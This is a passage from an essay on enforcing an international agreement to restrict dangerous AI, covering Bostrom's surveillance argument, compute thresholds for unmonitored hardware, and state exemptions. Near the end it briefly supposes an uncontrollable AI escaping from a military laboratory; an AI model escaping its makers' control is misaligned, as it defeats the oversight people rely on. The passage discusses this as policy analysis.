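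Restrictions on publication are a much bigger step because they limit what people may say. They also have a poor record, according to Bostrom. American agencies tried and failed to keep researchers from publishing strong encryption methods in the 1970s and 1980s. More recently, the debate over publishing certain bird flu experiments may have drawn more attention to them. A scientist whose journal rejects a dangerous paper can send it to another journal or post it online. But Bostrom adds that the public might never hear about the successful suppression of a discovery, so the known cases may make secrecy look less effective than it is.

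Searching private computers would affect far more people and might still miss the violator. A scan of a billion computers that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would send the police to 100,000 innocent owners. Someone with a forbidden model could hide it by encrypting it or keeping it on a drive he seldom plugged in. The police could get round this by watching him use the computer. Bostrom points out that the authorities in his Panopticon wouldn't need to break any encryption, because they could see everyone's screen and keyboard. A government determined to find every copy of a model would therefore have a reason to move from searching computers to watching people.

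### How long controls on large facilities are enough

Supporters of a treaty say that controlling large facilities requires no general surveillance, which is true for a training run on the scale of Grok 4. The claim isn't quite true of the whole draft agreement, which would also restrict research and let inspectors interview researchers. Those measures would affect thousands or tens of thousands of people, far fewer than general surveillance would.

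The claim stops being true once somebody can train or run a dangerous AI on equipment that ordinary people own. For training, when that happens depends on how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. A good gaming computer has very roughly a hundredth of the computing power of 16 H100 chips, the draft agreement's limit for unmonitored clusters. A training run that first fits on 16 H100s will fit on the gaming computer about four years later if the requirement falls threefold a year, or about 20 months later if it falls 16-fold a year. Until then, governments could lower the limit and inspect more offices and university departments, but afterwards they would have to search homes.

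Inspecting large data centres could suddenly stop being enough to control a finished model. If its developer publishes the parameters or a thief leaks them, people can run the model elsewhere on a few chips. Complete enforcement would then require monitoring anyone with that much hardware, so protecting the parameters of dangerous models also protects everyone else's privacy.

Restrictions on research have a similar justification. If they slowed the yearly fall in the computing power needed from threefold to 1.5-fold, the step from 16 H100s to a gaming computer would take about 11 years instead of four. Governments would intrude on a fairly small profession to delay having a reason to intrude on everyone. This is reasonable if one expects people to use the extra years to develop defences, but not if one expects the restrictions to spread to other research and never end.

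If no defence exists by then, governments will have to choose between something like the Panopticon and accepting that somebody will probably build the AI. Bostrom mentions a milder version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags. That might restrain known extremists, but it would miss a curious researcher with no record.

### Who restrains the enforcer

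All these measures assume that the enforcers obey the rules themselves. In Bostrom's argument, the enforcer could be a single superpower rather than a democratic world government. He says this would in theory be enough to prevent devastation, if the superpower became so dominant that it could impose safety on the rest of the world in an emergency. Everyone else would then depend on that superpower's restraint.

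Watching citizens does little to restrain their government. Bostrom thinks it could make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing people, conscripting them and spreading propaganda. A state with perfect surveillance could stop every private AI project in its territory and still race rival states to develop AI.

Governments also tend to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act leaves out military projects, and Illinois's law doesn't cover government laboratories. Governments have serious reasons for this. A state can't open its military computers to foreign inspectors without risking its secrets, and if it gave up military AI entirely, it might be defenceless against a rival that cheated. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar exception for five nuclear powers, and it has still helped to keep nuclear weapons from spreading.

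An exemption is more dangerous for AI than for nuclear weapons. A warhead normally does nothing until somebody launches it, but an AI that its makers can't control could escape from a military laboratory as well as from a company. Secrecy would also leave fewer outsiders to notice a mistake. If a ban stopped every private developer but exempted two states, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly going ahead, the chance that at least one did so would still be almost 10 per cent. If all went well, the exempt states would have both superintelligence and the power to stop anyone else from building it.

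Under the draft agreement, the United States and China would inspect each other. This is a better safeguard than trusting either government alone, as long as neither can block inspections of its own sites. But if the two governments agreed to ignore each other's violations, smaller countries could do little about it.

As a compromise, inspectors might count the chips and measure the power use at military sites without seeing what the computers were doing. Governments could then keep the work secret at any site too small for a dangerous training run, but would have to open larger sites to closer inspection or remove some of their chips. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has announced that it would accept even this.
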